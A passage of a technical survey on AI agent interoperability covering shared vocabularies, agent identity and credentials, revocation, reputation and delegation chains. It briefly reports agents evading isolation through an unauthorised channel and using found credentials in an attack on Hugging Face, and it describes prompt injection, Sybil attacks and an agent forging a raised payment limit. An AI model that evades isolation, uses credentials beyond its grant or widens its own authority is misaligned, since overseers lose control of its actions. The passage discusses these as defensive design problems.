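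JADE, the most widely deployed framework built on FIPA's work, offered the standard message types but, according to Chopra and colleagues, did not implement their formal meanings. A developer could label a message "inform" and send it without any check on what the agent believed. Chopra and Singh (2012) add in *Agent Communication* that the standard meanings were rarely adequate for a particular application, so developers introduced further layers of meaning without documenting them.

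Later writers disagree about what went wrong. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for laboratory instruments, says that the mental-state definitions were impractical to implement and verify. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) puts more weight on FIPA's poor fit with the web. FIPA required its own platform, directories and transport services, while the rest of the industry was building on web standards, and tools that bridged the two hid the mismatch without removing it. In the Agentcities experiment, even agents that followed the standards needed side agreements before they could work together.

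*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that a FIPA message had a field naming the ontology its content used, but FIPA gave a receiver with a different ontology no way to work out how the two corresponded. Poslad (2007), in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, found a similar problem inside FIPA's own specifications, whose parts used different formalisms with no common ontology to connect them. Poslad still thought that FIPA's model had more potential in 2007 than when its designers first proposed it.

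The JADE case suggests that the verification problem did not stop adoption, since developers could ignore the formal meanings. The lack of agreement on content and competition from the web probably hindered adoption more. But the verification problem would have mattered for auditing even if FIPA's standard had been widely adopted. Millions of agents could be sending correctly formatted "inform" messages today, and auditors would be unable to tell which of them broke the rules.

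Newer protocols work well with web technology but mostly don't define what a message's content means. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, carries messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Both use formats that web developers already know. *A Layered Protocol Architecture* describes a travel agent program that sends a booking agent a plain-language request inside a standard message. The protocol guarantees that the message is well formed, but the receiver's language model has to infer what an ambiguous request means. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) warns that prompts have replaced explicit message types, with less predictable results.

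### How many translations are needed

If companies keep their own vocabularies, somebody has to translate between them. Mapping each of 20 vocabularies directly to every other takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 mappings, while mapping each to one common vocabulary, the hub, takes only 20. With 100 vocabularies, direct mapping takes 4,950 mappings and a hub takes 100.

However, a hub adds a step to each translation. A message from the traveller's agent to the agency goes from the agent's vocabulary into the hub, then into the agency's vocabulary. The message from the agency to the airline takes two more steps. If each step preserves the meaning 95% of the time and errors are independent, the request reaches the airline intact in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases. Direct mappings of the same quality would need only two steps, which raises the figure to about 90%.

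Errors are probably not independent, because cancellation terms are difficult for everyone and seat numbers are easy. If every step failed on the same bookings, 95% would get through without error, compared with 80% if no two steps failed on the same booking. The independent case is therefore close to the worst case.

An auditor can be more accurate than the agents were by translating each company's original record into the hub once, instead of relying on a message that has been translated four times. Each record then has a 95% chance of being right, and a mistake in the agency's record doesn't carry over into the airline's. This only works if the companies keep their original records, not just the translated ones.

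Some translation losses are unavoidable: if the hub has only a yes-or-no field for refunds, no mapping can carry over the airline's finer categories. A rule such as "no vouchers" then cannot be checked from the translated record. Nian and colleagues describe missing fields that cause the same problem.

A similar loss occurs when two systems share only a more general term. Beaumont, Yan and Collier, in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, propose three levels of description so that different kinds of agent can explain themselves to each other. Two agents of the same design can describe their plans in detail, while an agent built on a language model and one built on explicit rules may have to use broader terms such as "how" and "wish". Beaumont and colleagues list lost information, distorted meaning and how to evaluate the ontology among their unsolved problems.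 For flights, the equivalent would be two companies that share only the term "fare", which is too general to settle a dispute about cancellation.

### Finding the matches

Ontology matching is finding which terms in one ontology correspond to terms in another. Programs compare the terms' names, definitions and positions in the class hierarchy, then propose pairs. Researchers score the programs by precision (P), the share of proposed pairs that are correct, and recall (R), the share of correct pairs that the program found. The F-score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

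The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative has compared programs that match terms between vocabularies on common test sets since 2004. In one long-running test, programs match about 2,700 terms for mouse anatomy with about 3,300 for human anatomy. By the mid-2010s, the best had an F-score of about 0.94. The best scores at that time were closer to 0.7 on a set of small ontologies about organising academic conferences. Anatomists largely agree on what a kidney is and often use the same name for it, whereas people who describe conferences divide up the subject in different ways. Travel companies are probably closer to the conference case.

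Language models can read two companies' definitions and recognise that a "no-show penalty" and a "forfeit for non-attendance" may be the same charge, but they can't supply a distinction that neither company wrote down. If the airline's documentation says only "refundable: yes", even a very good model has to guess whether a voucher counts as a refund.

An average score is also weak evidence of whether a mapping is safe to use in an audit. A travel vocabulary might have 500 terms, and a refund dispute might depend on only five of them. A program could match 98% of the terms correctly and still get all five wrong. A more informative test would be to translate a few hundred old bookings whose conditions are known and check whether rules such as "no non-cancellable fares" give the same verdict before and after translation.

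If a model translates each message separately, it might translate two identical bookings differently, and an auditor could not easily reproduce either result. Having the model propose a mapping once, for people to review and publish, avoids this. Software then applies the same mapping to every record, and the auditor can trace a mistake to the line in the mapping that caused it.

### Same name, different meaning

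The most dangerous pairs of terms are those that look the same but differ in meaning, because a program could easily match them by mistake. Singh's contribution to *Research Directions in Agent Communication* uses the example of a price quote. On a stock market, a quote reports the last price at which somebody traded. In a shop, it is a firm offer. In an auction, it may be the latest bid, which the next bidder has to beat. A field called `quote` containing 240 looks the same in all three settings.

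Commitments show where the meanings differ. The shop's quote commits it to sell at 240 euros, while the stock market's quote creates no such commitment. If the agency's agent treats an airline's indicative price as a firm offer, the traveller may authorise a payment of 240 euros for a seat that turns out to cost 400. A vocabulary that defines "firm quote" and "indicative quote" by the commitments they create would let an auditor see who made the mistake.

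Software can draw false conclusions when it treats approximate matches as exact. Suppose the agency maps "premium economy" to "economy", and the airline maps its own "premium economy" to "business". If the hub records both mappings as equivalences and treats the two "premium economy" terms as the same, a program can infer that economy and business are the same class. W3C's SKOS vocabulary for linking terms has separate relations for exact, close, broader and narrower matches, which prevent this error if people use them carefully.

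### When a vocabulary changes

Changing a field's meaning while keeping its name is worse than renaming it. A renamed field, like the one in OpenTelemetry's conventions, tends to produce an obvious gap in the results. But if an airline decides in March that "refundable" includes vouchers, a query over the whole year will run without errors and give wrong answers for part of that period.

The basic precaution is to put the vocabulary's version number in every record and never reuse a term with a new meaning. Each mapping then has to specify which versions it connects, and someone has to keep the old mappings for as long as people can dispute old bookings. Suppose each of the 20 groups revises its vocabulary twice a year. Each revision requires checking one mapping if the groups use a hub, or 19 if they map directly to each other, so the yearly total is 40 checks with a hub and 760 without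 one. A change to the hub affects all 20 mappings, so the hub should change rarely.

Drift also happens inside companies. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that a business's documented terms, procedures and software permissions diverge because different teams maintain them on different schedules, and that human judgment has made up for the difference. For example, an agent that reads only the "flexible" field on a fare would miss what an experienced booking clerk knows, which is that those fares aren't flexible in August. Shariff's diagnosis is plausible, but the proposed remedy, an ontology that links these descriptions, is untested.

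### Who controls the shared terms

Whoever defines "refundable" decides some disputes in advance. Airlines would probably prefer a definition that includes vouchers, while travellers would probably prefer one that requires cash. An industry body that represents airlines has the expertise to write a travel vocabulary but also has a stake in its definitions, so agencies and consumer groups would want a say in changes.

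FIPA took responsibility for a public list of message types, each with a unique name and a formal definition. Singh prefers to let each community of users write its own definitions and to standardise how they change. A community could add a term, narrow an existing one for a specific setting or broaden it to cover several, but would have to state each time what commitments the term creates. Travel companies could then add "hold a seat" without asking hospitals or banks, and outsiders could still see how it differed from "reserve".

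Recent efforts to write an ontology for AI agents show how much depends on routine upkeep. Di Maio (2026), who chairs a W3C community group on knowledge representation, reviewed a related group's work in a March mailing-list message. The project had classified a contract both as a social object and as a relation between parties, which are different kinds of thing. It also relied on an ontology whose web address returned an error. Di Maio asked for clearer rules on how the two groups related, to avoid uncoordinated standards. Her own group's set of categories had no adequate place for execution records or cryptographic proofs, which an auditor would need most.

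These are early drafts, and people can fix a dead link in an afternoon. But an auditor may need a definition ten years after the booking, when the volunteers who wrote the definition have left the project. Someone has to pay to archive every published version and to have people answer questions about what a term meant.

### One schema or many

A single schema removes translation errors between the companies that use it. *G2CP* (2026) takes this furthest by having agents refer to items in a shared knowledge graph. Two agents that use the same identifier mean the same item, so neither has to interpret the other's wording. This is attractive inside one organisation, but three companies would have to agree on the graph, and agree again whenever one of them introduced a new type of fare.

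A common schema can also hide disagreement. If the airline's systems distinguish four kinds of refund and the schema allows only two, the airline's staff still have to translate four into two. They will do this internally, probably in code that no auditor sees, whereas others could challenge a published mapping.

Local schemas let each company record what it knows in its own terms, but the mappings between them need constant maintenance. They are still worth using for most fields, because few disputes will depend on those fields. The companies would do better to agree on one definition for each of the few fields that determine who owes whom money, such as the price, the cabin and the cancellation terms, before any agent starts buying. They should also keep the original entry next to the translated one, so that an investigator who doubts a mapping can redo it.

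## Identifying agents and verifying their credentials

Even if the three companies agree on what "refundable" means, their records still have to show which agent bought the ticket. Suppose the airline's log lists the buyer as "BookingAgent". That name could refer to the product, the deployment, the running copy, the underlying language model or the agency itself.

### What an agent identifier refers to

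The right level of identification depends on what the auditor wants to know. If agents at many travel agencies have started buying business-class tickets by mistake, they may all use the same model, so the auditor needs the model's name and version. If only one agency's customers are complaining, its prompts and settings are more likely to be at fault, and the auditor needs to identify its deployment. To find the log entries for a single ticket, the auditor needs an identifier for the running copy or the conversation. A traveller who wants a refund mostly needs the name of a company.

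In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for identifying individual instances of AI systems. They define an instance as one user and one history of interaction, or roughly a chat session. Each ID contains an identifier and attributes such as documentation, certifications and past incidents. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history. The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, where the first part is the same for everyone who uses the system and the second is unique to the instance.

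Chan and colleagues also suggest that a session the user saves and reloads should keep its ID, because earlier incidents may help to explain its later behaviour. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch would get its own ID with a link to the original. A new model would get a new system identifier, as would a fine-tuned version (one that somebody has trained further). A sub-agent's ID would link to the ID of the agent that created it, so police investigating scam calls from many sub-agents could trace them to one user.

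Here is how five kinds of identifier would respond to changes at the booking agency. "Session" means an instance in Chan and colleagues' sense.

| Change | Model | Deployment | Running process | Session | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency starts a second copy to meet demand | Same | Same | New | New for each new conversation | Same |
| A server restarts and reloads the traveller's conversation | Same | Same | New | Same | Same |
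| The agency switches to a newer model | New | Depends on its policy | May stay the same | New system part | Same |
| The agent starts a sub-agent to compare fares | May differ | May differ | Usually new | New, with a link to its parent | Usually the same |

The process and the session are easy to confuse. One process on the agency's server may handle fifty travellers' conversations at once, and one conversation may move between processes. If the log records only the process, an auditor can't tell which traveller's request led to the ticket. A model update is also easy to miss. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent's behaviour may change without the agency's own process restarting.

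*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar rules. A long-lived agent keeps its ID through restarts as long as its memory and main attributes persist, while each run of a short-lived agent gets a new one. A copy also gets its own ID, which should record the agent it was copied from. Software has to create these links, and it can miss some. Chan and colleagues concede that if a user pasted the text of an old session into a new one, the company running the system would not see the connection.

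*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, explains why methods for identifying people work poorly for agents. An agent may respond differently to the same input, so its behaviour can't identify it. Anyone with the files can copy it, and no cryptographic test distinguishes the copies. Many agents also keep no memory between sessions, so nothing continuous ties an identity to them. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles. This seems too strong. Companies can also copy web servers, and many servers keep no memory between requests, but certificates have identified them well enough for about thirty years.

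### From an identifier to a credential

Any program can use the name "BookingAgent", so an identifier alone doesn't prove an agent's identity. A credential is a signed statement about an agent that another party can verify. Most schemes use pairs of keys. The agent's side signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The credential links the agent's identifier to its public key, and the agent shows that the credential is its own by signing a new message with the private key.

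Chan and colleagues list three attacks that an ID system has to prevent. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections, issuers' signatures and a secure link between the ID and the agent's output address these attacks. But the recipient also has to trust the issuer, and even an honest issuer's information can be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

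Many agents have no such credential. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, secret strings that work like passwords for software. In *Agent Identity Framework*, Sharif (2026) reports that 99.4% of more than 1,900 servers that give agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif is proposing a remedy and so has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that most of these servers can't prove their identity.

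### Workload identity

A workload is software that runs for a particular purpose, such as a payment service or a booking agent. Large companies run thousands of workloads and already need to tell them apart. Many use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) to do this. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is writing related standards.

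Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture*, build their design around trust domains. A trust domain is a set of systems that accept the same authority for issuing identities. The agency could name its trust domain after its web address, and its agent's identifier might then be `spiffe://agency.example/booking-agent`. With SPIFFE's standard software, the agent would get and use a credential in roughly this way:

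1. The agency's administrators register the identifier, along with the properties that a program must have to receive it. For example, it may have to come from a particular software package and run under a particular account.
2. When a copy of the booking agent starts, a helper program on the same machine checks these properties.
3. The agency's credential service issues a short-lived certificate that links the identifier to a public key. The private key stays with the agent's software, the helper program or the platform they run on.
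4. When the agent contacts the airline, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The airline checks the agent's certificate against the public keys of the agency's trust domain, which it must have obtained securely beforehand.

The encrypted connection often ends at a gateway in front of the airline's servers, so the booking system behind it would receive only the gateway's identity. The agent can still identify itself by attaching a signed token to each request. The signature covers details of that request, so a thief who copies the token can't use it to buy a different ticket. Salowey and colleagues recommend logging both the identity used for the connection and the identity used for the request.

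*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents and gives each agent exactly one identifier. It also bars the language model from accessing the agent's credentials. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection), and these might cause the model to reveal a private key if it had access to one. Ordinary software around the model must therefore hold the keys and create the signatures.

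The working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft by September 2026, but some engineers had doubts. At the IETF meeting in July, one participant opposed adopting it at that stage because it mixed up different definitions. Another did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether software with only a client name and a secret counts as one. In a separate presentation, a speaker described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request they sent to an airline, for example, would seem to come from the parent agent.

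Proposals also differ on what an identifier refers to. Salowey and colleagues let each trust domain decide whether its identifiers mean a service, a workload or a single running instance, so the airline can't tell from the name alone whether "booking-agent" is one process or five hundred. Sharif requires any two instances running at the same time to have different identities. Salowey and colleagues also suggest that a gateway could replace detailed internal names with a general one when a request leaves the company, to avoid revealing how its systems are laid out. This is sensible for security, but the agency then has to keep its own record of which process sent each request, or nobody will be able to find out later.

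Workload identity is the most mature option available. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and WIMSE in production together with OAuth, the usual standard for granting software limited access. However, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that SPIFFE identifies the infrastructure, not the model. The airline would learn that the agency's approved software was calling, but not which model was choosing the fares.

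### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Not every agent belongs to a company with its own credential service. A decentralised identifier (DID), which follows a W3C standard, leads to a short document that lists the owner's public keys. The document may be on a website or a blockchain. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of a DID, for example that an agent has passed a security test. The booking agency could use the two together as follows:

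1. The agency generates a pair of keys for its agent and publishes the DID document.
2. An issuer, such as a testing company, examines the agent and signs a credential about it.
3. The agent's software keeps the credential and the private key in a digital wallet.
4. The airline sends a random number, which the agent's software signs. The airline takes the public key from the DID document and checks the signature.
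5. The airline checks the issuer's signature on the credential and looks up whether the issuer has revoked it.

The DID alone shows only that somebody controls a key, but the credential can include test results as well as a name. In *AgentDID* (2026), the issuer tests whether the agent has access to the tools it claims to use, then runs benchmarks chosen for the agent's field. The credential records each benchmark's name, version and score, with a link to the full report. This would tell the airline more about the agent than a SPIFFE certificate does, if the airline trusts the testing company.

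Ramil and colleagues argue that centrally issued identifiers are a poor fit for agents, because people copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms with no common registrar. This argument is good for agents with no established operator but weaker in the flight example, where all three companies have web addresses and can issue identifiers as fast as they can start agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that a decentralised system still needs somebody to coordinate the registries, revocation lists and rules about whom to trust.

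*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a working prototype in which agents begin a conversation by proving that they control their DIDs, which a shared ledger records, and exchanging credentials from third parties. The evaluation showed that this is feasible but found limitations when an agent's language model alone controlled the security steps. This finding fits Kasselman and colleagues' rule about keeping credentials away from the model. Checking a signature is a calculation with one right answer, so there is little reason to let a language model decide whether to do it.

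### Name services and registries

Before the traveller's agent can check anyone's credentials, it has to find a booking agent. The simplest method is a file at a standard web address. Google's A2A protocol uses such a file, called an "Agent Card", to list an agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The agency writes its own card and can sign it to protect it from tampering, but no third party confirms that the claims are true. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) traces the development from such files to distributed registries with signed entries.

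*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory that works much like the certificate system for secure websites. The agency applies to a registration authority, through which a certificate authority issues the agent a certificate. The certificate links the agent's public key to its registered name and its organisation, and the agent keeps the private key. The airline needs only the certificate authority's public key to check the certificate. To revoke a certificate, the certificate authority adds it to a published list or reports it as revoked when somebody asks.

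*Beyond DNS* (2025) separates an agent's address from claims about the agent. The operator of a central index signs a small entry containing the address. Whoever vouches for the agent's capabilities signs a second record describing them. An agent could then gain or lose a certification without any change to the index.

A registry can also name the responsible person directly. *AICID* (2026) proposes a public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each record gives the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator, and its published work. An auditor would want much the same information about the booking agent. But a registry entry needs to be tied to a cryptographic key, because anyone can copy an identifier from a web page. Chan and colleagues note that ORCID, the equivalent system for human researchers, offers no reliable way to check that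 someone quoting an ORCID is its owner.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports measurements from a prototype registry:

| Operation | Average | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent | 58 ms | 127 ms | 153 ms |
| Finding an agent | 25 ms | 32 ms | 165 ms |

The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 queries per second. Even a slow lookup of 165 milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer. These figures can only cover automated checks, because 58 milliseconds is too short for a person to read a company's registration papers.

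### Trust between companies

The airline still needs a reason to accept credentials from the agency's issuer. The two companies could make a bilateral agreement in which they exchange public keys and define their identifiers. This suits partners that do a lot of business together, but the number of agreements grows as quickly as the number of direct mappings between vocabularies. Connecting 1,000 agencies with 300 airlines would take 300,000 agreements.

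In a federation, each of the 1,300 companies joins once and accepts the credentials of the other members under common rules. *Beyond DNS* describes several ways to connect groups that have their own issuers, including signing each other's keys and building bridges between registries. But one careless issuer can give bad agents credentials that every member accepts. A cautious airline could therefore demand more than membership, such as credentials from two independent auditors.

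Salowey and colleagues describe how a request can cross from one trust domain to another. The agency's agent presents its internal credential to the agency's token service, which issues a token for use outside the company. The agent exchanges this token at the airline's token service for an access token to the booking system. The airline never has to interpret the agency's internal credentials, but it needs the agency's public keys. The WIMSE architecture doesn't specify how to find them, so companies now arrange this among themselves. At the July meeting, two engineers proposed that each trust domain publish its keys in a standard document.

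A web address shows who controls a website, but that may not tell a traveller which company owes the refund. Financial firms already use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for a registered organisation. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees these codes, also runs a system of digital credentials called the vLEI. The foundation authorises issuers, and an issuer gives a travel agency a credential for the company. People who act for the agency can also hold credentials that state their roles. The agency could extend this chain by signing its agent's credential with a key that its company credential covers. An auditor could then trace the agent to a legal entity, but the credentials would not show how well the agent books flights.

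Companies can also publish their keys on a shared ledger, a database that several parties keep copies of so that none can change it unnoticed. This would help an auditor establish which key the agency was using on the day of the purchase. But the ledger only shows that somebody registered the key, so the airline needs other evidence that the agency did.

An airline can use different methods for different requests. It might reasonably want a legal-entity credential for the agency and a fresh workload credential for the agent when the request is for a 1,840-euro ticket, but it probably doesn't need to know who is asking about departure times.

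### Revocation

If a thief steals the booking agent's private key, the agency has to stop other companies from accepting it. Workload systems mostly rely on credentials expiring, and Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. If a certificate lasts an hour, the thief can use the key for an hour at most, unless they can also get the certificate renewed. An hour is still long enough for an agent that buys a ticket every ten seconds to buy 360 of them.

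Verifiable credentials can last for months, so their issuers need a way to cancel them. In a common design, the issuer publishes a list of zeros and ones, gives each credential a fixed position in it, and revokes a credential by changing its zero to a one. The prototype in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) checks such a list. An airline that downloads the list once a day could accept a revoked credential for almost a day. The agency can also remove a stolen key from the agent's DID document, but this helps only if the airline fetches the document again.

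Cancelling a credential does not necessarily end the sessions an agent has already opened with it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a compromised agent with active sessions at three services. The server that issued the agent's token can cancel the token, but a service that has stored the agent's permissions may continue to honour them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend security alerts that services can subscribe to, and would require a service that receives one to stop using the old permissions. This seems right, but services that don't subscribe won't receive the alerts.

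The agency also has to revoke access at the right level. Blocking the model because of one bad booking would cut off every agency that uses it. Blocking a single process would do little if the agency's software immediately started another with the same faulty prompt. Sharif criticises OAuth because it revokes access for a whole client application rather than for the individual agents running under it.

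Some credentials remain valid because nobody remembers to revoke them. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, lists dormant credentials and identities that outlast their agents among the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Expiry is a good defence, since a forgotten certificate eventually stops working by itself.

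An auditor instead needs to know whether the credential was valid at 14:05 on the day of the purchase. The issuer therefore has to keep dated copies of its revocation lists, and the companies have to keep old certificates and public keys. With hourly renewal, a single process uses 8,760 certificates a year.

### Reputation and cheap identities

An airline might accept an unfamiliar agent because other services have had good experiences with it. Chan and colleagues would let an ID link to a record of past incidents, and *Beyond DNS* includes reputation scores for the issuers of credentials. Chan and colleagues suggest that reputation could also discourage people from lending their IDs, since the borrower's misconduct would stay on the ID's record. But a lasting record also reduces users' privacy by making them easier to track.

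Reputation deters fraud only if it is expensive to start again under a new name. Suppose a dishonest agency gains *g* euros from a fraudulent booking, then abandons its identity and registers another for a fee of *c* euros. Established agents earn *r* euros more per booking than newcomers do, and it takes *n* bookings to become established. If the agency is certain to be caught, fraud pays whenever

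*g* > *c* + *nr*

If an agency gains 1,500 euros from fraud and then takes a new identity, it pays a 1-euro fee and loses an advantage of 10 euros per booking during the trial period. With a trial period of 50 bookings, the new identity costs 501 euros, so the fraud still makes a profit of 999 euros. A trial period of 150 bookings raises the cost to 1,501 euros, just enough to deter fraud. If only half of all frauds are detected, the cost must be about double that. Honest newcomers must complete the same trial period, so a strict system also protects established agencies from competition.

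When identities are easy to create, one operator can also pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The dishonest agency could register a thousand agents and have them leave each other good reviews. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this takes only computing power, whereas a human conspiracy needs willing participants. Fast registries make the attack easier. At 19,000 registrations per second, the prototype registry could create about 1.6 billion identities a day, so it would need to charge applicants or check who they are.

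Attaching reputation to the company as well as the agent would help. A thousand copies of an agent would then share one record, and a new agent from a reliable company would not have to start without one. Setting up a new company usually takes more time and money than generating a key, although in some countries not much more. A separate record for each deployment would still be useful, because a company with a good record can run an unreliable agent.

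An agent can also keep its good reputation after it has changed. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who builds up a reputation with one model and then secretly substitutes a malicious one under the same DID. This can also happen innocently, when an agent's capabilities change but the trust placed in it stays the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift". Huang and colleagues' framework includes a hash of the model, a short code that changes if the model does. Ramil and colleagues object that this depends on an outside issuer and doesn't show which model is running. Their own framework also compares the agent's behaviour with its past record. That could catch a crude substitution, but agents vary so much from one run to the next that it would probably miss a subtle one or raise many false alarms.

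### What a valid credential leaves open

A credential identifies an agent without guaranteeing how it will behave. The booking agent could have a current certificate, a legal-entity credential behind it and excellent test results. If hidden instructions on a web page then led it to buy the wrong ticket, every signature would still be valid. Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate the container but not the content, meaning the model, its instructions and its intentions. Special hardware can prove that a server is running a particular piece of code, but it will run a hijacked agent just as it runs any other. Like average scores for vocabulary matching, good test results can't show whether a particular case, such as this traveller's booking, is one of the failures.

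A person or agent may also use a valid credential that belongs to someone else. Biometric Update, citing an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised communication channel when they were supposed to work in isolation, and that around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. An investigator whose logs recorded only the names on the credentials would have traced the attack to their rightful owners. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, since an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed.

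## Linking each action to the authority behind it

The airline's log may prove that the agency's agent bought the ticket, but the refund also depends on whether anyone had allowed that agent to spend 1,840 euros on a business-class seat. An auditor therefore has to trace the permission from the traveller to the purchase.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides this path into five layers: the person, the company that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools they call. It also separates the flow of authority from the flow of information. For example, a fare list goes from the airline to the traveller's agent, while permission to pay goes the other way. An agent can learn from a web page that business class is on sale, but it can't get authority to buy a seat from that page, and it treats information as authority if it obeys instructions planted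 there.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

OAuth's usual method for passing on authority is token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another that it can use elsewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When an agent deals with an airline on a traveller's behalf, an impersonation token names only the traveller, so the airline believes it is dealing with the traveller directly. A delegation token names both the traveller and the agent.

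To get a delegation token, the agency's agent sends a token server a "subject token", which represents the traveller, and an "actor token", which represents the agent itself. The server checks both and may issue a token like this one (without the times):

```
{ "iss": "https://tokens.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "traveller",
  "scope": "book-flight",
  "act": { "sub": "agencys-agent",
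           "act": { "sub": "travellers-agent" } } }
```

The outer "act" claim names the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the previous actor. Read from the inside out, the claims show that the traveller's agent passed the task to the agency's agent, which is now calling the airline. A related claim, "may_act", can state in advance who is allowed to act for the traveller.

The nested claims are useful as a history, but under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only" and the airline must not consider them when deciding whether to grant access. The claims also contain only identities, so an auditor could see that the traveller's agent came first, but not that it had passed on a 300-euro limit. Cancelling the traveller's original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that other agents obtained with it.

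The airline also has to trust the latest token server to have copied the history correctly. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed extension, would add independently signed evidence for the earlier steps. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking a chain over several exchanges, and they propose six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain.

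### Each grant may only narrow the last

Most proposals for agents add a rule that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If *S*ᵢ is the set of actions permitted at step *i*, the rule is

*S*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ᵢ

For the flight, the grants might look like this.

| Grant | Cabin | Price limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to their own agent | Economy | 300 euros | 18:00 |
| Traveller's agent to the agency's agent | Economy | 280 euros | 17:30 |
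| Agency's agent to the airline's agent | Economy | 280 euros | 17:00 |

A business-class ticket for 1,840 euros falls outside all three grants. If the third grant read "business, 2,000 euros", the auditor would know that the agency's agent had exceeded its authority. If the second grant already read that way, the traveller's agent would be at fault. The airline's agent has separate authority from the airline to issue any kind of ticket, so a purchase should need permission from both sides.

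Token exchange allows a token's authority to be narrowed but doesn't require it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a program can request and receive a token with more authority than an earlier party in the chain had.

When an agent delegates to several others at once, individual price limits may not keep their total spending within budget. Suppose the traveller's agent has a budget of 300 euros and gives two agencies a limit of 300 euros each. Both grants obey the subset rule, but the agencies could spend 600 euros together. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires the limits of all concurrent grants to add up to no more than the remaining budget. Two limits of 150 euros would probably leave neither agency able to buy a ticket, so the traveller's agent would do better to collect quotes before authorising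 one agency to pay.

Checking the rule also requires a shared vocabulary. Software can easily check that 280 is less than 300, but it can't determine whether "premium economy" falls within "economy" unless somebody has defined the terms. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* leaves each field of use to specify how to compare scopes.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), ordinary software, rather than the agent, calculates each agent's scope as the overlap between the authority it received and the authority its role allows. The design also sets limits that can be lowered but not raised along the chain, including one on irreversible effects. If the traveller set that limit to zero, the agency's agent could not buy a non-cancellable ticket at any price, provided the software knew which fares were non-cancellable.

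Narrowing an agent's authority limits the damage it can do but doesn't ensure that it chooses well. An agent with a 300-euro limit can still pay 299 euros for a bad economy seat when a better one costs 120.

### Stopping an intermediary from raising the limit

Someone in the middle of the chain may want to change the limit. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested this on a simulated medical claim that passed from a client to a patient's agent, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including forged senders and replayed requests. The attack that succeeded expanded the hospital's grant to include permission to approve reimbursements. The check confirmed that the right parties appeared in the right order, but did not compare their permissions. This was a test of one component, so it doesn't show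 that an outsider could have defeated the whole system.

In a separate experiment, researchers gave the hospital's agent the secret key that protected the authorisation record. The agent raised the maximum payment from 120 to 9,000 euros and recalculated the protective code, and the altered record passed the checks. All the participants used the same key, so anyone who could verify a record could also forge one. An agency with the shared key could change the traveller's limit from 300 to 2,000 euros and present the airline with apparently valid evidence.

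Giving each party its own private key prevents this forgery. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) uses a token to which each agent appends a signed block. The first block sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum number of handovers. Each later block records who gave authority to whom and for what purpose, and may narrow the permissions. A block that widens them fails verification. The last agent can optionally add a block recording the outcome and cost.

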